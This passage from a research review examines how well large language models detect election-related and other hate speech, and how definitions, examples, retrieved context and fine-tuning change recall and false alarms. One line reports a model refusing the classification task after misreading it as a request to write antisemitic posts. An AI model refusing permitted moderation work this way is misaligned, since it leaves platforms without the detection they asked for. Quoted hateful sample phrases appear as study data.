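The comparison of six models gives no support to the idea that a recent training cutoff is enough to catch hate speech tied to an election. If missing knowledge caused most of the misses, models with more recent training data should have done better. GPT-4o's data ended in October 2023, a year before the first posts, but it agreed with the crowdworkers about hate speech more than any other model did (kappa 0.46). Gemini 2.5 Pro's data ran to January 2025, after the election, and it agreed least (0.28). Gemini's low agreement may come from false alarms rather than misses, because it applied nearly every label more often than the other models did. The search terms also help older models, because they ensure that every post mentions the election by name.

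In a larger study, *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's moderation model on 726,566 posts from the five weeks around the 2024 US election. The model flagged 11.8% as harassment but only 1.8% as hate, and the hate was concentrated in debates about identity. At least one post in ten was therefore labelled harassment but not hate, and would stay up if an operator acted only on the hate category. These figures are the model's labels, so they don't show how often it was wrong. But they fit the idea that much election hostility passes a hate speech check because of its target, even when the model flags the post as abusive.

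Evidence from outside the United States suggests that LLMs flag more political comments than older classifiers do. Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *From Ground Trust to Truth*, collected 9.28 million comments on South Korean political news from 2024, a year with a parliamentary election. They compared three prompted Korean LLMs with classifiers trained on older datasets, none more recent than March 2022. On articles about parliament and the parties, the classifiers labelled 63% of comments offensive and the LLMs 82%. The two methods agreed on 78% of the comments, which implies that the LLMs alone flagged about 21% and the classifiers alone about 1%.

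The older classifiers may have missed new forms of abuse that the LLMs recognised. But the researchers had no human labels for these comments, and they accept that the LLMs may have flagged too many. They also looked for offensive language, a much broader category than hate speech. At the least, these LLMs did not treat most hostile comments as ordinary political opinion.

Tonneau and colleagues found no dedicated hate speech model for Kenya, so an operator there has no local classifier to use when a general-purpose LLM misses election-related hate speech.

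The 2026 US midterms show how much hostile content a moderator may have to review. Christopher reports that a non-profit organisation analysed replies on X to ten candidates in close races and found that violent threats and wishes of harm rose fivefold before the vote. Moderators need very recent knowledge to recognise some hostile posts. One Facebook post predicted that Michigan's senator-elect, the target of an Islamophobic campaign, "won't be around too long". A model trained before the campaign might read this as a prediction about a political career. Christopher doesn't report how often AI moderators missed such posts.

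### Moderators that can look things up

An LLM moderator with web access could look up a new term without waiting for someone to update its prompt. *WATCHED* (2025) presents an AI agent that supports human moderators and can look up slang in Urban Dictionary, a website where users define words. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine LLMs with web search to judge whether new Chinese terms are toxic. Both papers address terms a model has never seen, but neither focuses on elections.

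Some systems add knowledge without any search. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts posts by the kind of information a moderator needs to judge them. One category covers posts with clues to a time, place, person or event, such as "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard from ships. For these posts, an LLM first writes an explanation of what the post refers to, and a smaller model uses it to reach a verdict. The explanation draws only on what the LLM learned in training, which can include the history of the slave trade but not a nickname from last week's debate.

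Search should help most with a word like "ferrylings", if someone has already explained it online. It would help less with "umbrellas", because the model would first have to identify an ordinary word as one to look up, and searching for every word in every post would be slow and bring in irrelevant material. An operator still has to decide in the policy whether a party's voters deserve protection and whether a call to keep a religious group off the council is hate speech, because search can't settle those questions.

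## Does a more specific instruction recover the missed posts?

A more specific instruction sometimes recovers missed posts. It can change what a model counts as hate speech, which helps when the model understood a post but didn't classify it as hateful. In tests so far, however, adding a definition reduced models' agreement with human labels about as often as it increased it. Adding labelled examples has worked better, but it doesn't help every model.

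### What an instruction can change

Operators can paste their platform's rules straight into the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a prompt as three pieces of text joined together:

prompt = instruction + policy + content

The operator then uses labelled posts to choose a threshold that gives the desired precision or recall.

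Changing the policy can change the verdict even if the model gets no new information about the post. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two opposing policies for hate speech. The permissive one removes a post only if it "explicitly dehumanizes people based on protected characteristics". The strict one removes anything that could be considered disrespectful toward any person or group, and adds "When in doubt, remove." A model that followed whichever policy it was given would leave "DonTheCon" up under the permissive policy and remove it under the strict one.

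Neither policy would tell a model that "ferrylings", in the invented post, refers to immigrants.

A new prompt may raise recall only because the model flags more posts of every kind, as it would with a lower threshold. If recall rises and the false-positive rate doesn't, the model has become better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

### Definitions

In an early test, the shortest prompt worked best. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the HateCheck sentences with three prompts. The direct prompt gave a generic instruction, the context prompt added information, and the chain-of-thought prompt also asked for reasoning.

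| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Share of harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.89 | 0.98 | 27% |
| Context | 0.91 | 0.85 | 18% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.88 | 0.81 | 21% |

The researchers had expected the opposite order. They suggest that a complex prompt may obscure an already difficult task, or that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. They didn't test either explanation. The context prompt's results look mostly like a shift in the boundary, because the model missed more hate but also raised fewer false alarms. Confusion better explains the results of the chain-of-thought prompt, with which the model missed more hate and raised more false alarms than it did with the context prompt.

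Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested which parts of a definition matter. They broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the list of protected traits and the exceptions. They wrote new definitions from these elements in uniform wording, so that prompts differed only in the elements they included.

They tried the definitions on three small LLMs and three datasets, with 3,901 posts from each. The effect depended on the model:

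- Llama 3 got its best macro-F1 without any definition on two of the three datasets. On HateCheck, it scored 84.8 without a definition and at most 80.1 with one.
- Mistral improved on two datasets when the definition included a list of traits, the possible consequences of hate speech and a statement that hate can be implicit. Its score rose from 78.6 to 81.7 on HateCheck and from 56.1 to 62.2 on a set of deliberately difficult posts.
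- Flan-T5 did better with every definition than without one, but its largest gain was only about four points.

Even the definition that a dataset's makers had used raised macro-F1 in only four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and lowered it in the other five.

Melis and colleagues report error rates for groups of HateCheck sentences, but not precision or recall. One group contains hate phrased less directly, for example as a question or an opinion. Another contains harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a quotation that the writer condemns. Each definition in the table also lists protected traits.

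| Prompt | Mistral: indirect hate missed | Mistral: harmless lookalikes flagged | Llama 3: indirect hate missed | Llama 3: harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 18.8% | 34.8% | 1.7% | 47.6% |
| Definition that mentions implicit hate | 15.7% | 28.4% | 0.4% | 67.2% |
| Definition with an exception for attacks on personality, ideas or opinions | 27.1% | 23.3% | 1.6% | 53.9% |

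Mistral missed less hate and raised fewer false alarms with the definition that mentions implicit hate than with no definition. Llama 3 already missed almost no hate, and the same addition mainly made it flag more harmless sentences. Adding the exception made Mistral raise fewer false alarms but miss more hate. An operator who copies a policy's exceptions into a prompt could therefore unintentionally lower recall.

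The wording of a definition also matters. Llama 3 scored 74.2 with one dataset's own definition and 70.7 with the researchers' basic definition, although both contained the same elements.

HateDecide, the October 2026 evaluation by Paschalides and colleagues, found equally mixed effects in newer systems. It tested definitions on six decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers as Jev and Laya do, and on CoPE, an LLM trained to apply written policies. Across four datasets, adding the dataset's definition and label descriptions significantly improved macro-F1 in 8 of 28 comparisons, significantly reduced it in 8, and had inconclusive effects in the other 12. CoPE's score fell by about two points on every dataset, despite its training in applying policies.

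The definitions changed between 3% and 28% of the decision models' verdicts. On one dataset, the definition changed 21% of the verdicts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight LLM, correcting the verdict on 7% of the texts and introducing errors on 14%. The commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, always received a definition, so HateDecide doesn't show whether definitions help them.

In a bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested two small LLMs with seven definitions of hate speech from platforms, laws and academic theory. Overall performance stayed fairly stable across the definitions. The models usually classified explicit hate correctly but continued to struggle with sentences that depend on context, and some errors occurred with all seven definitions. Dragomir attributes those errors to the models' limitations rather than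 to ambiguity about what counts as hate. This fits the test in which Hy4 Preview still made most of its extra misses for women when given a definition that listed sex.

### Policies, and an instruction written for one subtype

A platform policy is longer than a definition, but it still leaves many cases open. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite policies based on the category definitions of two hate speech datasets. On HateXplain, the model flagged too much, labelling as hate speech 41% of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group. On Social Bias Frames, which includes implied stereotypes, it mostly made the opposite error, missing group bias about nine times for every false alarm.

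The most detailed test of an instruction for a single subtype concerns antisemitism. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) used the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which many governments and institutions have adopted. The short definition comes with a list of examples, some of which are controversial because they concern criticism of Israel. An operator who adopts the full text therefore also takes a position on when such criticism becomes antisemitic.

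Patel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 11,315 tweets, 1,953 of which annotators had labelled antisemitic under the IHRA definition. They compared prompts with increasing detail:

1. A question about antisemitism without a definition.
2. The same question with the short definition.
3. The definition with the full list of examples.
4. The full text and the phrase "Let's think step by step".
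5. The full text and five specific steps, which they call Guided-CoT.

The short definition made little difference to most models' F1 and slightly lowered it for some. The full text helped most models, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B got worse. When the researchers asked these two models to define antisemitism, neither mentioned the IHRA, which might mean their training data included less of its definition. But a third model also didn't mention the IHRA, and the full text didn't make its results worse.

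The five steps helped much more consistently. The steps were to break the post into parts; look for sarcasm, quotation and coded language; decide whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it; compare the post with the IHRA text; and judge the author's stance toward Jewish people. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 of 0.57 with the full text alone and 0.66 with the steps, based on the majority verdict from 30 runs in each case.

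Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The steps about sarcasm and quotation, the author's purpose, and the author's stance helped most. Most models may have done slightly better without the step telling them to compare the post with the IHRA text. The improvement therefore seems to come more from directing the model to features of the post it would otherwise overlook than from repeating the policy.

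The researchers publish exact precision and recall only for the guided prompt, on an earlier version of the dataset with 6,941 tweets. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.62 and 0.80 for a version of GPT-3.5 trained on labelled antisemitic posts. Llama came close to the trained model's recall and raised fewer false alarms, but it still missed more than a fifth of the antisemitic tweets.

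The steps also reduced refusals. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused because it misread the task as a request to write antisemitic posts, but with the guided prompt it refused only 0.07% of the time. A refusal becomes a miss if the platform's software treats it as "no violation".

Many of the remaining errors came from posts whose meaning depends on context outside the text. All eight models misclassified 260 tweets, and most of the missed antisemitic ones were quotations or news reports. The annotators could see images, links and replies, while the models saw only the text. Some of the models' explanations included requests for more context, which the researchers agreed was necessary. The models also mistook a misspelling of "likes" and the name of the baseball player Kiké Hernández for an antisemitic slur, even with the policy in the prompt.

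Even the shortest prompt in this study specified antisemitism, so the results don't show how much recall an operator gains by naming a specific type of hate speech instead of asking "Is this post hateful?".

### A separate question for each criterion

An operator can split a definition into questions, such as whether a post targets a protected group and whether it is abusive, and flag the post only if every answer is yes. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" to each question for a share a of hateful posts, and its errors on different questions are independent. With k questions, its recall is

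recall = aᵏ

If a model has a 0.9 chance (a) of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, recall is 0.81 with two questions and 0.59 with five. Real errors often occur together, which makes the loss smaller, but errors adding up across questions could still explain why a rule tree cut GPT-5 mini's recall so sharply on German posts.

In HateDecide, asking models several separate questions instead of one significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons on three datasets and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, it improved results for none of the ten models and significantly worsened them for three. The models received the same definition and rules in both cases, so the extra text can't explain the difference.

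Five of the six improvements came mainly from fewer false alarms. In the sixth, Jev detected 112 more hateful texts. In other cases, recall fell sharply. Laya's fell from 0.55 to 0.28 on one dataset, most often because it classified hateful texts as unintentional, and that of a model called Decider fell from 0.76 to 0.17 on HateCheck.

With GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, separate questions raised recall and lowered precision on all three datasets, but neither model's macro-F1 improved significantly. The questions recovered missed hate, but the extra false alarms cancelled out the benefit by that measure.

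Paschalides and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the threshold for the single question worked as well as asking separate questions. They used 200 labelled texts to choose the new threshold, and compared the two methods for three models on three datasets. Separate questions did better in one of the nine cases and worse in three, with no clear difference in the other five. For these models, much of the benefit of extra questions may therefore come from changing how readily the model labels a text as hate.

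With separate questions, an operator can still see which criterion decided a verdict. The decision models identified the group mentioned in a HateCheck sentence with macro-F1 above 0.92, but none exceeded 0.54 when identifying the kind of abuse in another dataset. Descriptions of the categories roughly doubled Jev's score on the kind of abuse but did not change its score on the group. Detail seems to help more with unfamiliar categories than with ones the model can already recognise.

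### Labelled examples

Examples can show a model how annotators decided cases that the written rules don't settle. Ten random examples helped GPT-3.5-turbo only a little with detecting sexism in Chinese posts. Mazzoni and Failla instead gave Jev and Laya the five past decisions most similar to each new post.

On HateModerate, the Facebook policy set, Jev's results were as follows. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures.

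| What Jev received | Recall | Share of harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 98.2% | about 68% |
| Written rules and five similar examples | 96.5% | about 52% |
| Five similar examples, with codes in place of rule names | 92.6% | about 30% |

Jev already caught nearly all the violations with the rules alone, so the examples mostly helped by reducing false alarms. The prompt without written rules had the highest accuracy, but it also gave Jev fewer answers to choose from, which may explain some of the improvement.

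Jev had more room to improve on comments from six Reddit communities, where it had to identify which community rule a comment broke. With the rules alone, it named the right rule for 37% of the violations. Adding examples raised this to 62%, while the share of acceptable comments it correctly cleared stayed at about 68%. Most of these rules don't concern hate speech, but the result shows that examples can recover missed violations without adding many false alarms.

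Laya benefited much less. When it separated offensive posts from normal ones in HateXplain, examples raised its F1 from 0.57 to 0.59 but lowered its AUC from 0.60 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. It flagged more posts but became worse at telling the two kinds apart, so an operator who looked only at F1 would have thought the examples helped.

Badhe and Tiwari's method, LEDGER, turns labelled examples into written rules. One LLM analyzes another model's errors on 240 to 480 labelled posts and writes about ten rules to add to the policy. Each rule includes the conditions under which it doesn't apply, and the moderator checks for exceptions before violations. LEDGER also tracks which verdicts each rule corrects and which it makes wrong, then revises or removes the harmful rules.

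On HateXplain, where the policy alone had produced too many flags, the added rules cut false hate labels from 56 to 23 among 137 non-hateful posts about protected groups. On Social Bias Frames, where most errors were misses, the added rules raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, but false hate labels rose from 2 to 5 among 27 such posts. Badhe and Tiwari don't publish recall, but it probably rose on Social Bias Frames. The rules written for HateXplain, used unchanged, also improved two other models' results, so they weren't just correcting errors specific to one model.

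### When more detail raises recall

A more detailed instruction is most likely to raise recall when the model interprets a post correctly but applies a narrower definition of hate speech than the operator does. The added detail has to address that difference. For the tweets in CallMeSexist, a definition that only lists sex may not be enough, because the labels are much broader. For USElectionHate, the prompt would have to say that insults to candidates and their supporters count. Guo and colleagues tried neither instruction. The later study of 2024 election posts named the election in its prompt but did not test a generic instruction for comparison.

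A more detailed instruction tends to trade missed posts for wrongly flagged ones, or the reverse, when it makes the model more or less likely to flag posts in general. A warning that hate can be implicit may have this effect, as it did with Llama 3, and so may a list of exceptions. If the operator has the model's scores, adjusting the flagging threshold could achieve the same result with less effort.

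Adding detail to the prompt does little for recall if the model already catches nearly all the hateful posts, or if it lacks a fact that the added detail doesn't supply. The same wording can have opposite effects on two models, so an operator needs to measure recall and the false-positive rate on labelled posts of the relevant subtype before and after changing the prompt, and again after changing the model.

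## Does supplying the missing knowledge help?

Supplying missing knowledge helps most when it is about a post's context, such as the video a comment replies to. Supplying history or facts about a targeted group helps less, because large models have often learned these already but don't apply them when prompted only to judge whether a post is hateful. Further training on labelled hate speech can bring larger gains, but much of what a model learns is how annotators label posts.

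### Missing context on Reddit

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked it which comments it would remove. In the median community, it flagged only 40% of the comments that human moderators had removed. Misses made up 87% of its errors.

Two raters then read 244 of the errors, all from r/worldnews, a large news community. They attributed 49% of the misses to the model failing to recognise an attack, 21% to sarcasm and 8% to an attack on someone outside the conversation. In another 16%, they agreed with the model. Kumar and colleagues concluded that most errors came from missing context, which could be in the conversation, the post or shared knowledge about the world, but the raters didn't count missing context as a separate cause. One of the missed comments calls another user a "moron", which is recognisable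 as an insult without any context.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers retested GPT-3.5 on 4,131 replies it had misjudged, this time including the comment that each reply answered. This corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the misses. They retested only the errors, so the experiment couldn't show how many correct verdicts would have become wrong. It also covered all sorts of community rules, not just rules against hate speech. Still, the result suggests that seeing the conversation mainly helped GPT-3.5 clear harmless comments.

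### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

A model lacks knowledge if it can't explain what a post refers to when asked. For example, no rewording of the question would help a model explain the invented word "ferrylings", which was coined after its training ended. In other cases, the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, because it can explain the reference when asked but still clears the post.

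Kumar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the toxicity of 1,000 comments from 1 to 10. Without a definition of toxicity, its recall was 0.13. With a one-sentence definition, recall rose to 0.84, while precision fell from 0.85 to 0.69. The definition contains no facts about any of the comments, so GPT-3.5 must already have had the knowledge to recognise most of the toxic ones, even though it hadn't used it. Part of the increase in recall may be due to higher ratings for all comments.

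HateGuard's results fit the same pattern, since GPT-4 caught most event-related hate before anyone added the new terms to its prompt.

To check whether missing knowledge is the problem, an operator can ask the model, without mentioning moderation, to explain a post it missed. Supplying more facts might help if the explanation is wrong or leaves out what the post refers to, but is unlikely to help if the explanation is right.

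### Background written by a language model

Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, turned such explanations into input for a classifier:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the whole post and writes a short paragraph of background. The prompt asks for implicit meanings, sarcasm, obscure names and relevant world knowledge, and doesn't mention hate speech.
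2. An encoder, a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers, processes the post and the background separately.
3. The program joins the two lists.
4. A small neural network, trained on labelled posts, reads the joined list and decides whether the post is hateful.

Tests of the method used tweets from hate groups' accounts, where most of the hate is implicit, and memes, half of them misogynous. For memes, the encoder received the words in the image and a description of the picture.

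| Method | Macro-F1 on tweets | Macro-F1 on memes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, post alone | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Classifier, post and Wikipedia text about names in it | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Classifier, post and Gemini's background | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini asked directly for a yes or no | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Adding background information generated by Gemini improved the classifier by 3 points on tweets and 6 on memes. Adding text from Wikipedia made it slightly worse, partly because the lookup searched for each name without its context. For a tweet about Donald Trump's visa applications, the lookup retrieved a description of trump cards, whereas Gemini, given the whole tweet, described the visa programme.

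On tweets, the classifier did better with background information from Gemini than Gemini did when asked directly. This could mean that Gemini can supply relevant information that it doesn't use when asked a generic question. But the classifier's training on about 17,000 labelled tweets could also explain the gap, since it beat Gemini's direct answers even without the background. Brook and Markov didn't test Gemini with its own background included in the prompt, which would have separated the two explanations. On memes, Gemini's direct answers were slightly better than the whole pipeline's.

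The memes were also labeled for four kinds of misogyny. Adding the background raised F1 for violence from 0.54 to 0.65, but F1 for stereotypes stayed at 0.68. A joke about women belonging in the kitchen contains no obscure references, so background may add little.

Background can also cause errors. On the tweets, the classifier with background missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught without it, about a tenth of all the hateful posts in the test. It also wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts that it had previously cleared. Some of these changes are probably noise, because Brook and Markov trained the two classifiers separately, but others have a plausible explanation:

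- The classifier cleared "yes kill all christians" once it had the background, although the background itself stated that many definitions count such calls as hate speech. Brook and Markov suggest that a long, factual paragraph can make a short, hateful post look descriptive.
- It flagged a warning against joining the Groypers, a far-right movement, after the background described the movement's ideology.
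- It cleared a meme about drugging women's drinks because Gemini had mistaken Bill Cosby for a character in another sitcom and missed the point of the joke.

### Text about the targeted group

A system can also fetch text about the group that a post targets. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, built one from several copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash:

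1. The system identifies the group that the post is about, from a label supplied with the post or from a separate classifier.
2. A moderator model gives a first verdict of hate speech, not hate speech or unsure, and indicates whether it needs advice.
3. If it does, the system runs several searches on Wikipedia about the group and uses the results to set up a "community agent", a second model prompted to represent the group's perspective.
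4. The community agent assesses the post.
5. The moderator model combines both assessments into a final verdict.

For a post calling for "a return to how things were in the South before", the Wikipedia text would cover slavery and racial segregation, and so explain what the writer wants back.

The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences about each of six groups, taken from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset in which nearly all the hate is implicit. In the table, specificity is the share of harmless sentences that the moderator cleared.

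| Method | Recall, all six groups | Specificity, all six groups | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 42% | 98% | 45% |
| Few-shot prompt | 51% | 97% | 43% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 59% | 96% | 59% |
| Community agents | 75% | 97% | 71% |

The community agents raised recall without adding false alarms. But the gain in detecting hate about women seems to come from only six sentences. The percentages are consistent with a test containing 51 hateful sentences about women, of which the system caught 36 and the chain-of-thought prompt caught 30.

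When Gajewska and colleagues ran the moderator model without advice, its average recall was 35%, and it caught none of the hateful sentences about LGBTQ people. Comparing the advised model with this one exaggerates the value of the advice, because the same Gemini model did better with an ordinary zero-shot prompt. The moderator could answer "unsure", and the researchers may have counted those answers as misses when no advice followed.

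The study doesn't show that the Wikipedia text caused the improvement. Gemini's training data very probably included Wikipedia, so the articles may have added little new information. A second opinion, or an instruction to consider the targeted group's view, might have produced the same improvement. A fair test would include a community agent without retrieved text.

Even with advice, the system missed the sexism in the question of why anyone is still fighting for women's right to vote when women already have it. The researchers say that recognising it takes broader political knowledge. But Gemini surely has information about women's campaigns on pay and reproductive rights, so this looks more like a failure to use knowledge than a lack of it.

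The system also has to identify a post's target before it can search, and identifying the target is the hard part when the post is coded, like the invented one about umbrellas.

### Searching the web for cultural background

Wikipedia is a poor source for slang and recent jokes. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) instead tested web search on Korean comments that annotators had labelled as offensive or not. GPT-4o searched for phrases that needed explaining and wrote a factual note that didn't judge whether the comment was offensive. On 12 hand-picked comments, the notes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 92%.

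In a larger test, three runs of GPT-4o judged 171 comments with the notes, and all three agreed on 143 of them. The results for those 143 depended on the kind of knowledge involved:

| What the comment requires | Comments | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as the name of a historical organisation | 54 | 76% | 76% |
| Korean attitudes towards a topic | 41 | 76% | 78% |
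| Internet memes and slang | 48 | 65% | 81% |

The notes made no difference for comments that required factual knowledge, perhaps because GPT-4o's training had already covered the facts. They helped most with memes, which change quickly and may appear less often in training data. The comparison probably overstates the notes' benefit, since it covers only comments on which the three runs agreed when given the notes. Park and colleagues also report a single accuracy figure for offensive and inoffensive comments together, so the results don't show how many misses the notes prevented.

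Some knowledge may not be online. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) asked 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities for examples of insensitive speech and explanations of why it hurts. GPT-4 retrieves these explanations when it writes feedback on a post. The researchers evaluated the feedback but didn't test detection, so the study doesn't show whether such a collection would help a moderator miss less of this speech.

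### Telling the model what a comment replies to

The clearest evidence that added knowledge raises recall comes from a test where the models could not have known the missing fact. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) collected 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments on 15 YouTube and TikTok videos for *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*. They labelled 51% of them toxic, a category that includes personal insults, threats and demeaning jokes as well as hate speech.

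Four models judged each comment twice, once alone and once with a short description of the video. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

| Model | Recall: without → with description | Precision: without → with | Harmless comments flagged: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% → 79% | 82% → 80% | 15% → 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% → 69% | 94% → 94% | 4% → 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% → 79% | 87% → 86% | 9% → 14% |
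| Claude 3 Opus | 52% → 63% | 93% → 90% | 4% → 8% |

When the models were given a description of the video, recall rose by 11 to 18 percentage points and precision fell by 0.2 to 4 points. For example, all four models missed the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" without the description, but flagged it when told that the video showed a Serbian politician struggling through an interview.

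The share of harmless comments flagged rose for every model, so part of the gain in recall could come from a greater readiness to flag. A standard measure called d′ ("d-prime") helps to separate the two effects:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If a model's scores for toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged, and a higher d′ means the model is better at telling the two apart. Calculated from the published counts, d′ rose from 1.41 to 1.61 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 1.97 to 2.17 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.60 to 1.88 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It fell from 1.82 to 1.76 for Claude 3 Opus. So the description seems to have made the first three models better at recognising toxicity, while Claude 3 Opus seems to have caught more toxic comments because its threshold was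 lower.

Precision held up partly because half of the comments were toxic, a much larger share than in an ordinary feed.

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic knew the videos and wrote the descriptions by hand, which no platform could do for every post. Even so, the description of a video of a man throwing money in the street didn't mention his hair, which many commenters mocked, and the models misjudged some of those comments. A description can also mislead. Two models didn't flag a harmless joke that a footballer deserved "veteran status" for a foul until they had the background on the match.

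For election posts, the equivalent would be to give the model the post being answered, the linked headline or the name of the candidate in the picture. A platform already has most of this information. None of these studies tested this on election-related hate.

### Further training on labelled hate speech

Training can add knowledge to the model itself. *From Specialization to Generalization* describes the largest such effort here, a model called HIPPO, published in August 2026. The researchers built it in four steps:

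1. They gathered 36 English datasets on hate speech and other harmful content, and removed duplicates, which left about 650,000 examples.
2. They rewrote every example as a question and an answer, such as "Should the text be classified as hateful?" and "yes". They kept each dataset's own categories.
3. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to produce the answers. This took about a day on one high-end graphics processor.
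4. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets, using examples kept out of training.

HIPPO scored an average of 70.3, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5-mini given the same kind of question and 50.4 for Qwen3-4B before the training. Most scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

HIPPO's advantage as a moderator is smaller than this 15-point lead over GPT-5-mini suggests, because many of the tasks involve naming the category of an abusive post or rewriting it politely. On the five tasks that only involve deciding whether a post is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous, HIPPO's average score is 3.6 points higher (78.2 versus 74.6).

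*From Specialization to Generalization* also reports a test that helps to show what the model learned. For each of the nine test datasets, the researchers trained another version without that dataset's own training examples. These are the results for detecting sexism, or hate against women among others:

| Test | Qwen3-4B, prompt only | Trained without this dataset | HIPPO, trained on all | GPT-5-mini |
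|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18: misogynous tweets | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| EDOS: sexist posts from Reddit and Gab | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 73.0 |
| HatEval19: tweets attacking women or immigrants | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |

On AMI18 and EDOS, the version not trained on the dataset still beat GPT-5-mini, so it must have learned something about sexism from the other datasets. On HatEval19, training lowered the score, and even HIPPO did worse than the untrained model. The researchers don't explain this result.

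Across all 17 tasks, training on the other datasets raised the average score from 50.4 to 56.4, and adding each dataset's own examples raised it to 70.3. About 70% of the total gain therefore depended on examples from the dataset being tested. A model can learn the dataset's topics and vocabulary from those examples, but also how its annotators judge posts. An operator whose policy resembles none of the 36 datasets should expect a gain closer to 6 points, unless it labels posts of its own for training.

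It is unclear from the scores whether training reduced misses or false alarms. The trained model was worse than the untrained version at classifying posts in languages other than English, and it was especially poor at recognising slurs.

HIPPO's training data included 2,400 of the 3,000 tweets that Grimminger and Klinger labelled during the 2020 US election. HIPPO's developers didn't test it on the other 600, so there is no result for it on election hate.

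### High accuracy on election tweets

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, April 2026) does report results on election tweets. The researchers trained versions of two LLMs, some on human hate speech labels and others on labels that four LLMs had given to about 240,000 web texts. They combined the four LLMs' labels either by averaging them or by using a program that had learned how much weight to give each LLM's labels. They tested the trained models on 16 datasets, including 1,117 of Grimminger and Klinger's tweets.

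About 13% of the election tweets are hateful, so a moderator that flagged nothing would have 87% accuracy. None of the trained models exceeded that. Llama 3.2 1B had 80–85% accuracy and a macro-F1 of only 52–62, while Qwen2.5-14B had 83–87% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 62–67.

These two measures are enough to estimate recall. If a model makes e errors on n tweets, then

TP + TN = n − e

macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + e) + 2TN / (2TN + e)]

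Accuracy gives e, and solving the two equations gives the number of hateful tweets that the model caught (TP).

| Model and training labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Recall (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing (calculated) | 87% | 47 | 0% |
| Llama, human labels | 83% | 52 | about 9% |
| Llama, human and machine labels | 85% | 57 | about 16% |
| Llama, machine labels only (learned weights) | 80% | 62 | about 45% |
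| Qwen, human labels | 87% | 66 | about 33% |
| Qwen, machine labels only (averaged) | 83% | 67 | about 51% |

With human labels alone, Llama caught about 13 of the roughly 145 hateful tweets. Its accuracy looked respectable because it cleared nearly all the harmless tweets. For each model, the version with the lowest accuracy in the table caught the most hate. Even the best of these versions missed about half of the hateful tweets, so training on general hate speech labels did not solve the problem of detecting election hate.

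Dang and colleagues also tried teaching BERT about online language from unlabelled text. They trained it to fill in missing words in 1.5 million English web texts, mostly from forums and similar pages, before training it on labelled posts. This raised its macro-F1 from 66.5 to 70.4 on the election tweets and from 85.1 to 86.7 on sexist and non-sexist tweets from Samory and colleagues' collection.

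Both of those test sets are about 13% hateful, so the rarity of hate can't explain why the election score is 16 points lower. The training data may explain part of the gap, since it contained about 1,400 sexist tweets but only about 150 hateful election tweets. The election labels are also hard to learn from because they mix insults to candidates with attacks on groups. More labelled tweets from the same election might raise the score, but many of them would teach the model that "DonTheCon" is hateful, which an operator with a policy like Meta's wouldn't want.

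## What does higher recall cost when hateful posts are rare?

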